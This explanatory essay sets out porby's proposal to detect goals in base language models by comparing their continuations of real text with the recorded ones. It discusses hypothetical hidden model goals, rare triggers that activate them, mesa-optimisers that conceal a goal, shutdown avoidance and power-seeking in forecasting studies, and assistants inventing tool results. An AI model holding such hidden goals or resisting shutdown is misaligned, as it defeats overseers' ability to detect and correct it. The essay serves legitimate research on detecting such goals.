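# Testing a language model for goals by comparing its continuations with real text

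## What it would mean for a text predictor to have a goal

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers build one by adjusting billions of parameters until the program predicts a very large body of recorded writing well. The program can then write new text by choosing one piece after another. Nothing in this procedure specifies an outcome for the program to bring about, but AI safety researchers ask whether such a model could end up with a goal anyway, meaning that its predictions lean towards some outcome more than the recorded writing would lead one to expect.

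*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a 2023 essay by a writer who posts on AI safety forums as porby, proposes a way to test a language model for goals. The tester splits a real text in two and has the model write a new second half, then scores both versions under many rules, each representing a goal the model might have, and looks for systematic differences. porby had not finished running any such test when he published the essay. Interpreting the results requires knowing what it would mean for a program that only outputs probabilities to have a goal.

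### Prediction, loss and sampling

Given a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle began to", and a model gives 0.60 to "boil", 0.30 to "whistle", 0.05 to "sing" and the remaining 0.05 to everything else. If the next word in the recorded text is "whistle", the model's log loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would have been 0.51 nats for "boil" and 3.00 for "sing". Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

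Log loss has a property that the rest of the subject leans on. Write q for the frequencies with which tokens really follow this text and p for the model's probabilities. The model's average loss is then

H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The first term, the entropy of q, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q; it is zero when they match and positive otherwise. A model therefore gets its lowest average loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If the kettle numbers above are the true frequencies, a model that matches them has an average loss of 0.97 nats (counting "everything else" as one outcome). Moving five percentage points from "boil" to "whistle" raises that loss by about 0.006 nats.

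Calibration is a related but weaker property. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time. A model that matches q in every context is calibrated, but so is a nearly useless model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in English. When porby writes of well-calibrated predictions, he means the stricter standard, in which the probabilities are right given all the preceding text.

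To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If it draws "whistle", the text that follows continues a story about a whistling kettle. During training on recorded text, however, the model's next input is always the token the human author wrote, whatever the model predicted.

### Goals in the text and goals in the model

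Much recorded text comes from people who want things, and predicting it well requires some account of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model, meaning a model that has had its predictive training but no further training into an assistant. The prefix concerns Linda, who hopes that her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a senior post. In the finished passage, David has been quietly pursuing the same post, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Similarly, given the opening of a chess game between two grandmasters, an accurate model puts high probability on strong moves, because grandmasters try to win. Given the first page of a fraudster's letter, it puts high probability on flattery and an invented deadline.

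Those moves and that letter are goal-directed. porby calls this trajectory-level instrumental behaviour. It is instrumental because the steps serve a later result, and trajectory-level because the goal shows in the sequence of tokens. The goal belongs to the player or fraudster the model is predicting, and it lasts only as long as the context calls for it. If the same model is given half a recipe for scones, it continues the recipe.

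Model-level instrumental behaviour would be a bias in the model's own predictions that serves some end beyond predicting the next token. For example, a model biased towards White winning at chess would give slightly too much probability to White's good moves and Black's blunders, whether the players were beginners or masters. A model biased towards readers handing over money would write fraudulent letters that were a little more persuasive than real ones, and product reviews that recommended buying a little more often than real reviews do.

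A model's errors would be evidence of a goal if many separate departures from accurate prediction favoured the same outcome. Errors alone are not evidence, since every real model makes mistakes. Skill, cunning or malice in the output is not evidence either, so long as the real text would have shown as much of it.

A harmful letter does the same harm whichever level the goal sits at. porby grants this in his *FAQ* on goal agnosticism (October 2023) and responds by comparing two systems that never lose to a human at chess. One is a predictor in a context that calls for superhuman play. The other has unlimited computing power and searches for whatever sequence of actions makes losing least likely, without considering anything else. Their moves may look alike, but the search also covers actions away from the board, some of which could be catastrophic. porby accepts that a user could prompt the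 predictor to produce the same catastrophic sequences, but his claim is about what each system does by default.

### Why an ideal predictor has no room for a goal

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby argues that an ideal predictor, one whose output distributions never depart systematically from accurate prediction, has no way to act on a goal that extends beyond the current prediction. A predictor's only output is a probability distribution over the next token, so to advance such a goal it would at some point have to output a distribution other than the accurate one, which an ideal predictor by definition never does.

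The conclusion is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't yet establish anything about existing models. It is useful because it replaces a vague question about what a network "wants" with the measurable question of whether the errors in its output distributions lean in the same direction. porby also has to explicitly exclude predictions that change the outcome they predict. In that case, several different distributions may all be accurate, and a model could favour one of them without making any error.

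Planning ahead inside the network does not necessarily bias its output towards a goal. Most language models are transformers, in which computation at later positions can use intermediate results from earlier ones. The computation at token 32 may therefore include work that does not help predict the next token but does help at token 64. In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby distinguishes this from biased output. A model continuing a rhyming couplet does well to compute likely rhymes early in the line, and it can do so while still giving every word the correct probability. He allows that doing work for later tokens may make some local predictions less accurate. He says the resulting errors do not seem to add up to a bias towards any goal, but that more detailed testing might find otherwise.

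### What predictive training penalises

Whether real models come near the ideal depends on training, and porby's main argument here, in the *FAQ*, takes up the goal that one might most expect a predictor to acquire: a goal of predicting well. A model with that goal would bias its early tokens so as to make later ones easier to predict. Now consider how the loss on a recorded passage of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, adds up:

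L = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the model shifts its probabilities at the fifth position. This changes the fifth term but not the sixth, because the sixth depends on the fifth token that the author wrote, not the one the model would have chosen. The bias makes the fifth term worse, and the sum doesn't include the later benefit that the bias is meant to produce.

In the kettle example, imagined passages that continue with "whistle" could be easier to predict than those that continue with "boil", by a total of one nat over the rest of the passage. A model that moves five percentage points of probability to "whistle" would still increase its average loss on that word by 0.006 nats. Its loss on the rest of the passage would not fall to make up for this, because the recorded text continues with "boil" 60% of the time whatever the model predicts.

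Reinforcement learning on whole episodes removes this protection. In that kind of training the model generates a complete passage y, some judge or rule gives the passage a single score R(y), and the procedure makes high-scoring passages more likely. In the simplest version, the parameters move in the direction

R(y) · Σₜ ∇ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

averaged over passages that the model itself generated. The score of the whole passage multiplies the term for every token in it, so an early token gets credit for what comes later. If the score measures how predictable the rest of the passage turned out to be, moving five points to "whistle" raises the average score by 0.05 nats, and training strengthens the shift. porby's own example is a predictor that earns points for the number of correct predictions over an entire episode.

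In *implied utilities of simulators are broad dense and shallow*, porby does not object to all reinforcement learning, since a suitable reward could reproduce the effect of log loss, though less efficiently. His concern is with rewards that come late and specify little about how to earn them. He describes a simulated two-legged walker that receives 100 points if it ever passes a certain line and nothing otherwise. If a bug in the simulator flings the walker sideways across the line at Mach 7, it still receives all 100 points. Adding partial rewards at every step, for moving as people do and for using little energy, leaves far fewer such solutions. He argues that log loss is an extreme case of this frequent, detailed feedback, because it grades every output immediately against a recorded answer.

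Broad training data also discourages preferences that are active in every context. A model that has learned from only one chess player could have something like that player's preference for winning positions, active everywhere, without predicting any worse. If the data also includes antichess, a variant in which each side tries to lose its pieces, training strengthens the antichess preference in antichess games, where it improves predictions, and weakens it in ordinary games, where it makes them worse. The model ends up with preferences that depend on context. If the data also includes forum arguments, computer programs and instrument logs, porby expects that almost no preference will fit all of it and survive training.

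Both arguments show which way training pushes, but the push is weak where a bias is small, as 0.006 nats suggests. Also, although the terms of the sum are separate in the formula, the network produces them all with the same parameters, so a parameter change that improves prediction in a million places could introduce a slight bias in a few others. Training would push against that bias but might not remove it.

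The loss acts only on text that occurs in training. On less familiar text, porby expects the model's errors to be mostly noise, with no consistent direction. The worrying alternative is a mesa-optimiser, an optimising process that forms inside the network, predicts well throughout training, and pursues something else once conditions change. porby thinks gradient descent is very unlikely to produce one, because its early forms would have the wrong goal before they were capable of concealing it, and the resulting errors would raise the loss. This argument is plausible, but nobody has observed the process at the relevant scale, and porby asks for experiments on it.

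Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) share his optimism in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where they also treat large language models as predictive models of the world. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue what its training objective rewards. They consider predictive models the easiest case of this problem they know of, because the objective is so simple. But they also warn of potentially fatal problems in using such models, especially when the models predict the output of other AI systems without the user's knowledge.

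### Goal agnosticism and the hope for corrigible systems

porby calls the property he hopes for goal agnosticism, and his definition in the *FAQ* has two parts. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. By negligible he means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. Second, nobody can correctly describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. If one insists on describing it as an agent that maximises a utility function, that function concerns only which output goes with which input.

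porby uses a toy case to show why he wants both parts. InertBot does nothing, DevilBot works towards the worst outcomes it can find, and a switch selects between them. The combined machine has no unconditional preference about the world, since its behaviour depends on the switch, so it passes the second part. It fails the first because flipping the switch blindly gives DevilBot half the time. porby likens a broadly trained language model to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, one of which is DevilBot. The figure is illustrative, and he says explicitly that someone who looked for that position might find it.

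A model can predict accurately without being goal-agnostic. A model that predicts one particular person perfectly, and has learned nothing else, makes no biased errors. porby still denies that it is goal-agnostic, because running it has the same consequences as acting on that person's preferences. Comparing a model's continuations with real text can reveal biased prediction, but it is evidence about goal agnosticism only if the model's training data were broad.

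porby cares about this property because of corrigibility, the willingness of a system to accept correction and shutdown. Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist changes, a problem that *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) tries to solve by other means. porby would avoid it by building on a component that has no such goal. An ideal predictor's utility function doesn't refer to a shutdown button, so the predictor has no incentive to guard or press the button. Ordinary software around the predictor can switch it off. The same reasoning suggests that the predictor has no motive to disguise its internal workings, so researchers would have a fair chance of understanding them.

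All of this fails if the predictor has acquired a goal, so porby wants to check whether it has. He expected to find nothing, and planned to title the write-up "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". Finding no goal in small models would change his view little. Evidence of a goal in an existing predictive model would matter a great deal, because it would rule out many of the designs he has in mind, and he would want to know early.

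The models that most people use in 2026 are not pure predictors, because developers fine-tune them after the predictive stage, commonly with reinforcement learning, to answer as a helpful assistant. porby points out that fine-tuning damaged the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, but he regards this as an odd side effect, not proof of a goal. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether such training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. The argument from log loss covers only the predictive stage, so it applies most directly to base models and does not settle that question.

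## The basic procedure, step by step

To look for a goal in a base model, a tester needs the model, a collection of real sequences and a list of candidate reward functions, which are rules for scoring a sequence. For chess games, the rule could return 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. For product reviews, it could count the sentences that urge the reader to buy.

porby sets out the test in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* as a short piece of pseudocode. For each candidate reward function, the tester does the following:

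1. Take a real sequence and cut it in half. The first half is the prefix, and the second half is the recorded continuation.
2. Give the model the prefix, and draw one token at random according to the probabilities it outputs.
3. Append that token, run the model on the longer sequence and draw again. Repeat until the new version is as long as the original.
4. Score both complete versions, recorded and generated, with the reward function.
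5. Add the two scores to two separate running totals.
6. After doing this for every sequence, compare the totals.

Write xᵢ for the prefix of the i-th sequence, yᵢ for its recorded continuation, ŷᵢ for the generated one and N for the number of sequences. The reward gap for a reward function R is then

G(R) = (1/N) Σᵢ [R(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) − R(xᵢ, yᵢ)].

porby compares the two sums directly. Dividing by N only makes collections of different sizes comparable. A positive gap means that the model's versions scored higher, on average, than the real ones.

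A perfectly accurate predictor has an expected gap of zero under every reward function. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If every factor matches the true frequencies, so does the product. The recorded and generated continuations are then two independent draws from the same distribution, and any difference in their scores is due to chance. A goal would produce a systematic difference for at least one reward function. But so would any ordinary prediction error, so a gap needs further investigation before it can be attributed to a goal.

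The procedure compares rewards rather than just measuring the model's log loss because a consistent bias can have almost no effect on the loss. Suppose the second half of a typical review has ten places where the writer might urge the reader to buy, and real writers do so 10% of the time at each. A model that gives this a 12% probability at each place will write an average of 1.2 such sentences per review, compared with 1.0 for real writers. This raises its loss by only about 0.002 nats at each place, or 0.02 nats over the whole continuation. A reward that counts these sentences is 20% higher on average for the model's text, because it adds up errors in the same direction.

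### Why the steps are as they are

Both versions start from the same prefix so that goals that come from the text cancel out. If the prefix is the first half of a fraudster's letter, the real second half will be manipulative, and so will an accurate model's. A rule that measures manipulation gives both versions high scores, and the difference is close to zero. If the tester instead compared letters the model wrote without a prefix to an unrelated set of real letters, the difference would mostly reflect how many fraudsters' letters each set contained.

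The rule scores the whole sequence, including the half that both versions share. If the rule counts something, the shared half adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Other rules can't score the second half without the first. For example, nobody can judge a chess move without knowing the position.

Feeding the generated tokens back into the model keeps the continuation coherent. Suppose that in a recorded game White takes a knight and Black recaptures, but the model samples a quiet pawn move for White. If the software then gave the model the recorded capture instead, as happens in training, the model would predict Black's reply in a game where the pawn move never took place. A sequence assembled from such predictions could have Black recapturing when White had taken nothing. Feedback also lets an early bias affect later tokens, which matters if the model has a goal that takes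 several moves to achieve. However, small mistakes also affect later predictions, so a generated text can drift away from anything a person would have written, even if the model has no goal.

Each token has to be drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Always taking the most probable token would produce a gap even for a perfect model. In the kettle example, "boil" has a true probability of 0.60 and "whistle" has 0.30, so the generated text would always have "boil". A rule that gives one point for "whistle" would then average 0.30 on real text and 0 on generated text.

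porby calls the cut at the halfway point arbitrary. A cut after ten tokens would leave the model free to turn the text into almost anything, and the scores would vary a great deal from one draw to the next. Cutting ten tokens before the end would leave a bias very little room to show itself. The middle is a reasonable compromise, but always cutting there has a drawback. With sequences of 400 tokens, the model never has to predict anything with fewer than 200 tokens of context, so the test would miss a bias that appears only near the start of a text. Varying the position of the cut would fix this.

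porby's code also makes the generated version exactly as long as the recorded one. Otherwise a rule that counts something would favour whichever version ran longer. But a generated text may then stop in the middle of a sentence, and a generated chess game may stop before anyone has won it, while the recorded game has an ending. A rule that looks only at the ending would need some way of handling unfinished games.

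A positive or negative gap can indicate a goal, because the direction depends on how the tester wrote the rule. If the rule gives a point for each White win, a model biased towards Black will have a negative gap. A tester who looked only for positive gaps would have to add the opposite of every rule to the list.

### What the pseudocode leaves open

For the last step, porby says in the code comments that there is no fixed threshold for too much divergence, and that the tester should judge the divergence relative to the recorded total and to the results for other reward functions. The check is a function named "CheckForSpooky", which he describes as a stand-in for whatever analysis the tester prefers. He adds that one would probably want to record all the results and analyse them afterwards.

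He concedes that the code is simplified and inefficient. In the pseudocode, the model writes new continuations for every reward function, although the continuations don't depend on which function will score them. A tester can instead generate them once, store them and apply every reward function to the same texts. With 1,000 sequences of 400 tokens and 100 reward functions, this cuts the number of model runs from 20 million to 200,000, counting one run for each generated token. The tester can also add reward functions later without running the model again. The disadvantage is that one very unusual continuation can affect the results for many reward functions at once, so those results are not independent.

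Even with this saving, the method is crude. Each time the software draws a token, it discards the probabilities the model gave to all the others. porby says his proposed tests "have the character of sledgehammers", and he strongly suspects that much more efficient and effective ones exist. As one refinement, he proposes sampling many continuations from a single suspicious position. He also points out that the tester only has to detect that some goal is biasing the model's predictions, which he thinks is probably easier than working out exactly which goal it is.

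### An invented example with four sequences

Suppose a tester has four product reviews and two reward functions. Reward A counts the sentences that urge the reader to buy, and reward B counts mentions of the brand name. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Review | A, recorded | A, generated | B, recorded | B, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
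| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Under reward A, the generated reviews total 8 and the recorded ones total 4, so the reward gap is (8 − 4)/4 = 1. We would expect this from a model biased towards getting people to buy things. Under reward B, the totals are equal and the gap is zero, so there is no sign that the model favours publicity for the brand.

Neither result is strong evidence. Half of the surplus under reward A comes from the fourth review, where the model happened to write three sentences urging a purchase. If it had written one, the gap would be 0.5. A perfect predictor could also have produced these figures. Three of the four reviews differ, all in the same direction, and three differences would agree by chance about one time in four. A tester needs many more sequences to make chance an unlikely explanation.

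The zero under reward B is no more conclusive. Each of the four reviews changed by one mention, and the two increases cancelled the two decreases. This could easily be noise. But if reviews 1 and 3 were of kitchen equipment and reviews 2 and 4 were of books, it could also mean that the model promotes brands in one kind of review and plays them down in the other. The total is zero either way, which is a good reason to follow porby's advice and keep the individual scores.

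The example also shows a problem with his suggestion to judge the divergence relative to the recorded total. Under reward A, the generated total is 100% higher than the recorded one. Suppose the tester adds 100 points to every review's score. The totals become 404 and 408, and the difference shrinks to 1%, although the model and the texts are the same. A percentage is therefore meaningful only if zero on the scale means something, as it does for a count. For other scoring rules, it makes more sense to compare the gap with how much scores normally vary between texts.

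### What became of the proposal

porby wrote the proposal for the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest with one track on corrigibility and another on goal misgeneralisation (an AI system staying capable in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal). According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers extended the deadline to 1 May 2023. He had meant to run some of the tests before submitting, but he came down with mononucleosis. In *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, which Akash posted in July 2023, the organisers reported 118 submissions, of which seven won final prizes and five received honourable mentions of $1,000. porby's entry was one of the honourable mentions.

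When he reread the essay that July, he still expected to publish his write-up of a failure to find any goal. In October, he wrote in his *FAQ* that part of his research was looking for evidence that systems he would expect to be goal-agnostic were not. He does not appear to have published the write-up, and nobody else seems to have published a run of the full test. The procedure is simple enough, though, that someone may have used a version of it under another name.

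porby did publish a different kind of test in February 2024, in *Soft prompts for evaluation*, and Nordby (2025) is the version of this work in the form of a paper, under the same title. A soft prompt is a short series of input vectors that an optimiser adjusts until the model behaves in some chosen way. The vectors don't have to correspond to any words. If a few of them are enough to produce a behaviour, then the model was already close to it, and if no number is enough, then inputs alone probably can't produce it.

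porby says that this method partly takes over from his earlier attempts to check for goal agnosticism. Since a goal of the model's own would make its predictions worse than they could be, a tester could look for one by optimising a soft prompt for nothing except accurate prediction and measuring how far the loss falls.

porby ran this optimisation on one model, the chat version of a small language model called TinyLlama, though his aim was to see whether it would undo the fine-tuning. The model's average loss on a broad collection of text fell from 2.3342 to 2.2935 with a soft prompt of 64 vectors, and to 2.2958 with one of 16. He concluded that it takes very little to make a model lose this sort of shallow assistant character.

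However, a fall in loss doesn't show whether the model's errors favoured a particular outcome, which is what the reward gap is meant to measure. A soft prompt can also lower the loss of a model with no goal by indicating what kind of text is coming. The newer method therefore doesn't replace the comparison with real continuations.

In the same post, porby regretted not having published his previous experiments and mentioned that he had used almost all the hours his grant paid for. There seem to be no published figures for the reward gap of an ordinary base model, so a tester who finds a gap of 0.2 will also have to produce comparison figures by testing other models and other reward functions on the same sequences.

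## Choosing the real sequences

The reward gap is an average over the tester's prefixes, so it can reveal a bias only in situations like the ones those prefixes describe. Suppose a model favours outcomes in which people hand over their bank details. No continuation of a scone recipe would advance that goal, so the model could continue a million recipes accurately and still have the goal. A test set needs coverage, meaning it must include the situations in which a goal would affect the output.

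porby attaches this condition to his own test. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, he expects the comparison to catch a model that steers towards text it can predict easily, provided that the test sequences cover the contexts where it could do so and that the model is not already working against the tester. He doesn't say how much coverage is enough.

### Texts in which a goal could show

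A goal that takes many steps to achieve will show only in long sequences with an outcome near the end. Complete chess games, negotiations by email and the minutes of a committee that eventually votes are suitable. A model biased towards White might never make a move that looks odd on its own, but White would win too many of the games the model completed.

Advice and persuasion belong in the set because readers act on them. The tester could use answers to medical and financial questions, fundraising appeals and campaign speeches, and should include arguments on both sides of the same issue. A model that is just more persuasive than human writers will strengthen the cases both for and against a new airport, while a model biased towards the airport will strengthen the case for it and weaken the case against it.

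Code has direct effects when somebody runs it. A model's continuation could send data to an outside server, skip a permission check or delete a log. Human programmers sometimes write such code too, mostly by mistake, and the recorded continuations show how often. The tester can also run the model's continuation and the recorded one in an isolated environment and score what they do.

Records of agents using tools are useful for a similar reason. An agent here is a language model that issues commands to other software, such as a file system or an email account, and reads the results. Its records include decisions about access, spending and whether to stop when told. However, a language model other than the one being tested usually wrote the recorded commands. If that model had a goal, a predictor that imitated it perfectly would have a reward gap of zero. Records of human system administrators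 typing commands avoid this problem. With either kind of record, a base model has to invent the tools' responses as well as the commands, and it may invent a success where the real tool would have returned an error.

The last kind is text about AI systems, including news reports, fiction, research papers and shutdown procedures. A goal concerning the model's own future, such as staying in operation or getting more computing power, would have few chances to affect its continuations of other text. Many of these texts feature fictional machines that seek power, and an accurate model will write about such machines too, so the recorded continuations have to come from the same genres. In some of these texts, the model may also be predicting its own output, in which case the recorded text is not enough to determine which prediction is accurate.

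These are guesses about where a goal would show up, so the tester also needs a broad sample of ordinary text. porby warns that a goal inferred from part of the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning may be extremely misleading about the rest. He would also look more closely at individual sequences that seemed risky or that a researcher had a hunch about.

### Dilution

A random sample of text is a poor way to find a bias that affects only a few contexts. Suppose a bias raises the reward by one standard deviation of the scores for different continuations of the same prefix, but only in 1% of contexts. The average shift over the whole sample is then 0.01 standard deviations. By the usual sample-size formula, a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 157,000 pairs of recorded and generated continuations to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift. Within the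 affected contexts alone, the same test needs about 16 pairs.

| Share of contexts affected | Average shift, in standard deviations | Pairs needed in a random sample | Random sequences that would include 16 affected ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1,570 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 157,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 15.7 million | 16,000 |

When the share of affected contexts falls tenfold, the required sample grows 100-fold, but the number of sequences a tester has to search grows only tenfold. Searching also takes little compute compared with generating new continuations.

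The search doesn't have to be accurate either. If the bias operates in only half of the selected contexts, the test needs about 63 pairs, and if it operates in only a quarter, the test needs about 250. A tester can therefore define each kind of text broadly, as long as they calculate a separate reward gap for each kind. Mixing all the kinds into one large collection would bring the dilution back.

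### Selecting and cutting by the prefix alone

Selecting texts in the obvious way, by looking for ones in which the relevant behavior occurs, produces a gap even for a perfect predictor. In the earlier example of product reviews, writers have ten chances to urge the reader to buy and do so 1.0 times on average. If the tester keeps only reviews in which the writer did so at least once, the average for the recorded text rises to 1.54. A perfect predictor sees only the first half of each review, so its continuations still average 1.0. The gap of −0.54 comes entirely from the selection.

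Selecting by the prefix doesn't cause this problem, because a perfect predictor has an expected gap of zero for every prefix taken separately:

E[R(x, ŷ) − R(x, y) | x] = 0.

The tester may choose prefixes by any rule that doesn't depend on what follows. For example, sales letters can each be cut after the customer's first question. They shouldn't be cut just before the salesman tells a lie, because the recorded continuation would then always contain a lie. Ready-made collections can also be selected by outcome. If a website publishes only the agent runs that succeeded, and the model learned from unselected runs, the model will seem biased towards failure.

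The tester should cut each real sequence where the outcome is still open. If White has already won a chess game by that point, for example, the scores of the real and generated continuations can't differ much. The continuations must also be long enough to reach the outcome, which in chess means playing to the end. The tester can let both run until they finish, up to a generous length limit, and apply a fixed rule to any that don't finish, such as judging the final position.

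If a bias is spread evenly through the text, longer continuations reduce the number of pairs needed, but not the total amount of text the model must generate. Suppose a model urges a purchase 12% of the time and people do so 10% of the time. Detecting this difference takes about 380 pairs if each review has ten places where a purchase could be urged, and about 96 pairs if each has forty. The total amount of text is about the same because each continuation is four times as long, and the model has more time to drift. Long continuations are worth this risk mainly for goals whose results appear late in the text.

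### Rare triggers

A goal might become active only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. If one context in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probability that a random test set of 10,000 contexts contains no triggers is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. The test would then miss the goal, however strongly it biases the model's continuations after the trigger.

If none of n randomly chosen cases has some feature, a tester can be 95% confident that the feature's true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. (The exact bound is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3.) After 10,000 continuations with no leaked password, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of including at least one context with the 1-in-100,000 trigger, a tester would need about 300,000 random sequences.

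The rule only works for events that the tester would recognise in a single continuation, such as a leaked password, and not for subtle changes like a slightly warmer recommendation. It also applies only to contexts drawn in the same way as the sample. A tester who finds no leaked passwords in ten thousand product reviews still has no upper bound on how often the model leaks them in shell scripts.

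Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show how to estimate what happens in contexts too rare to appear in the sample. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's output will show a specified behaviour. This probability is very low for most prompts, but the highest values in a sample rise fairly regularly as the sample grows. If p is the elicitation probability exceeded by one prompt in n, then −ln(−ln p) is approximately linear in ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

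Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. This gives a probability of about 0.002 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the top prompt in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

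They also gave one Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the smaller sample made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and in those cases the average error was 0.14.

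These are good results for such a simple extrapolation, but they don't transfer directly to the reward gap. A high probability of manipulative text may be accurate after the first half of a fraudster's letter. The recorded text has only one continuation for each prefix, so the tester doesn't know the true probability in that context and can't plot how far the model departs from it. The extrapolation also depends on the rarest contexts being more extreme versions of common ones. If a goal is active only after one exact phrase, the probabilities in other contexts would not reveal it. The experiments forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the kind of prompt.

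### Memorised passages

Large language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, especially passages that occur many times, such as software licences, famous speeches and well-known chess games. The generated continuation is then identical to the recorded one, so both have the same score under every reward function, even if the model is heavily biased when it writes something new.

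A model that gives each recorded token a probability of 0.999 has an 82% chance of reproducing 200 tokens exactly. If 30% of the test set consists of passages that the model reproduces exactly, a gap of 1.0 in the other passages shrinks to 0.7 overall. The effect is worse if the memorised passages are concentrated in one kind of text. For example, a model might show a bias in persuasion on obscure speeches but none on famous ones, which it has memorised.

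One remedy is to discard every pair in which the two continuations share a long run of identical words. This rule treats both continuations alike, so a perfect predictor's expected gap remains zero. Discarding sequences whose recorded continuation is very easy for the model to predict would bias the comparison, because it selects on the recorded text alone. In the kettle example, it would remove every text in which the author wrote "boil", but a perfect predictor would still write "boil" 60% of the time when continuing the remaining texts.

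It is better to use text that can't be in the model's training data, either because it was unpublished or because it was written after the data was collected. But recent text mentions events that the training data doesn't cover, and it may be machine-generated.

### Machine-written text

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of the software that detects machine writing.

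Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026) found signs of AI authorship in only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. They also used Common Crawl, and one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, but did not correct for the detector's errors. Because these estimates differ so much, a tester can't rely on any single figure for how much machine writing a collection contains.

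The share of AI-generated text is higher among new pages, which a tester would use to avoid memorisation. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied newly published websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. About 35% of these websites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

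Machine-written text among the recorded continuations can hide a bias. If a third of those continuations came from models that share the tested model's bias, a gap of 1.0 would shrink to about 0.67. Machine-written text can also create a gap when the tested model has no goal. Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes are about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023, and that certain words favoured by AI models have more than doubled in frequency. A model whose training data ended in 2022 would use both less often than the recorded text does, so any reward function affected by style would give the two different scores.

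A tester could try to remove machine-written sequences with a detector. The detector should examine only the prefix, because a filter that removed machine-like recorded continuations but kept all the generated ones would itself create a gap. Checking only the prefix lets through texts in which a person wrote the first half and a language model the second, so it also helps to choose sources with little machine writing. In the Pew sample, only around 1% of pages on American university and government domains showed signs of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most heavily linked websites and 27.5% for the least. But university and government pages contain few sales letters or fundraising appeals, so a sample drawn mainly from them would underrepresent those kinds of writing.

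Text from before November 2022 that never appeared online avoids both memorisation and machine writing. Examples include private letters, company correspondence and transcripts of local hearings, if their owners will release them. Such material is scarce, so I expect most tests to combine a small collection of it with a larger one of recent text.

Better test text doesn't change what the model learned in training. Visokay and colleagues point out that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and conventions of later ones, because developers train new models on web text, including text that earlier models wrote. If older models slanted their product reviews towards buying, a newer model could reproduce the slant by predicting those reviews accurately. Comparing its continuations with reviews from 2015 would reveal a gap that a comparison with recent reviews would miss.

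### Regenerating replies in real conversations

The closest published practice seems to be OpenAI's, which concerns assistants rather than base models. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described "production evaluations" in a December 2025 post. The successor to that method, deployment simulation, followed in June 2026.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. After the new model is released, they apply the same checks to its real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

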